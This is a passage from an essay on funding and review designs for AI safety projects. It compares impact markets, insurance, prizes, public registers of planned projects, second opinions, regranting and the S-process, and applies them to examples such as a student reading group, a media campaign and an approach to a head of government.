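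Payor suggested compulsory insurance. If a project did harm, its insurer would have to offset the harm by buying shares in good projects. This makes somebody pay, but only up to the insurer's collateral, and it requires an accurate estimate of the harm. People still disagree about whether founding OpenAI was good or bad, so it's hard to see how an insurer would settle a claim over it.

A team running an impact-market contest in mid-2022 responded by planning no contest for the following month and promising to consult people interested in the idea, including Paul Christiano and Scott Alexander.

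Paying for past work is less risky when failure can do little damage. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, has awarded $75,000 in prizes for existing work this year. SFF's new prize of $5–20 million, for AI companies that inspect each other's security, is riskier because a badly planned inspection could expose the secrets it was meant to protect. SFF offers to vet plans in advance, but requiring vetting would be better.

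### Registers and second opinions

A public register of planned projects, with a contact and starting date for each, would help organisers avoid duplicating work they wouldn't otherwise hear about. If one had existed in 2022, P.'s readers could have seen that somebody was going to approach Terence Tao and when to expect news. The register should also include abandoned plans and the reasons for dropping them, so that the next organiser can tell whether others overlooked her idea or rejected it.

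No such register seems to exist in AI safety. The nearest thing is grantmaking.ai, which *Find funding fast* describes as a public directory of projects with their funding needs, references and endorsements. Its first round in 2026 distributed $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, so later donors can find others that a reviewer has already judged worthwhile.

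An organiser who listed every minister in Europe on a register could discourage others from approaching them, so entries should expire after a few months unless the organiser reports progress. For plans too sensitive to publish, a trusted person could keep a private list and put two organisers in touch when their plans overlap.

A second opinion helps after a funder rejects a project, especially if the second funder is independent of the first and doesn't know the verdict. In the example of a hundred proposals, the first reviewers wrongly stop 18 good projects and rightly stop six harmful ones. Equally accurate second reviewers would rescue 14.4 of the good projects but also let through 2.4 of the harmful ones. If the longer wait reduces the value of the rescued projects by a fifth, second opinions do more good than harm as long as each harmful project does less than 9.6 units of harm. They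 are more suitable for a research group that has lost its funding than for a plan to brief a president.

Some funders already make second opinions easier to get. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants its Recommenders favoured beyond what Tallinn was funding, for other donors to consider. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so founders don't have to rewrite them. Of the two approaches, only importing applications brings a fresh judgement as well as someone else's money.

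### Which design for which project

| Design | Who can stop a project | Independence of the judges | Time | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice | Only the organiser | High if advisers write separately | About a week | She can go ahead anyway |
| Review above a hazard level | A majority of reviewers | Depends on who they are | About two weeks | She answers the written reasons |
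| Regranting | No single regrantor | Moderate, since regrantors follow each other | Days | She asks another regrantor |
| S-process | The funder or the company that runs it | Moderate, since Recommenders confer | Six to eight months | She applies to new Recommenders |
| Impact market | Nobody, if one investor is willing | Low, since investors guess what buyers will pay | As long as it takes to sell shares | She finds another investor |
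| Public register | Nobody | It involves no judging | Minutes | There is no refusal |
| Second opinion | Two funders, if both refuse | High if the second doesn't know the verdict | One more decision | She tries a third funder |

A student can start a reading group without going through any of the reviews. If she needs money for books or a room, BlueDot offers rapid grants of up to $20,000. The application takes about fifteen minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. If it refuses, she can ask another funder or hold the group at home.

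A mass media campaign needs more money and affects the reputation of people who have no part in it. The organiser should test its messages privately, then get written advice from people inside and outside AI safety. Several funders should then judge the campaign separately and approve it if a set number of them agree, so that no single enthusiast or objector decides. Regrantors could do this in two weeks, which matters if parliament is about to vote. Nobody should promise to pay for the campaign's results afterwards, because that would encourage the organiser to take risks by provoking outrage.

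Funders can do little to prevent a bad approach to a head of government, because it may cost only a plane ticket. The organiser should use a private list to find out who is already in contact with the leader's office, then ask a few reviewers, including someone who has worked in that government. Here she shouldn't count silence as consent, and she should go ahead only if most of those who reply support the plan, because she gets only one first meeting. If the leader will decide next week, though, three replies by tomorrow are more useful than nine that arrive after the decision.
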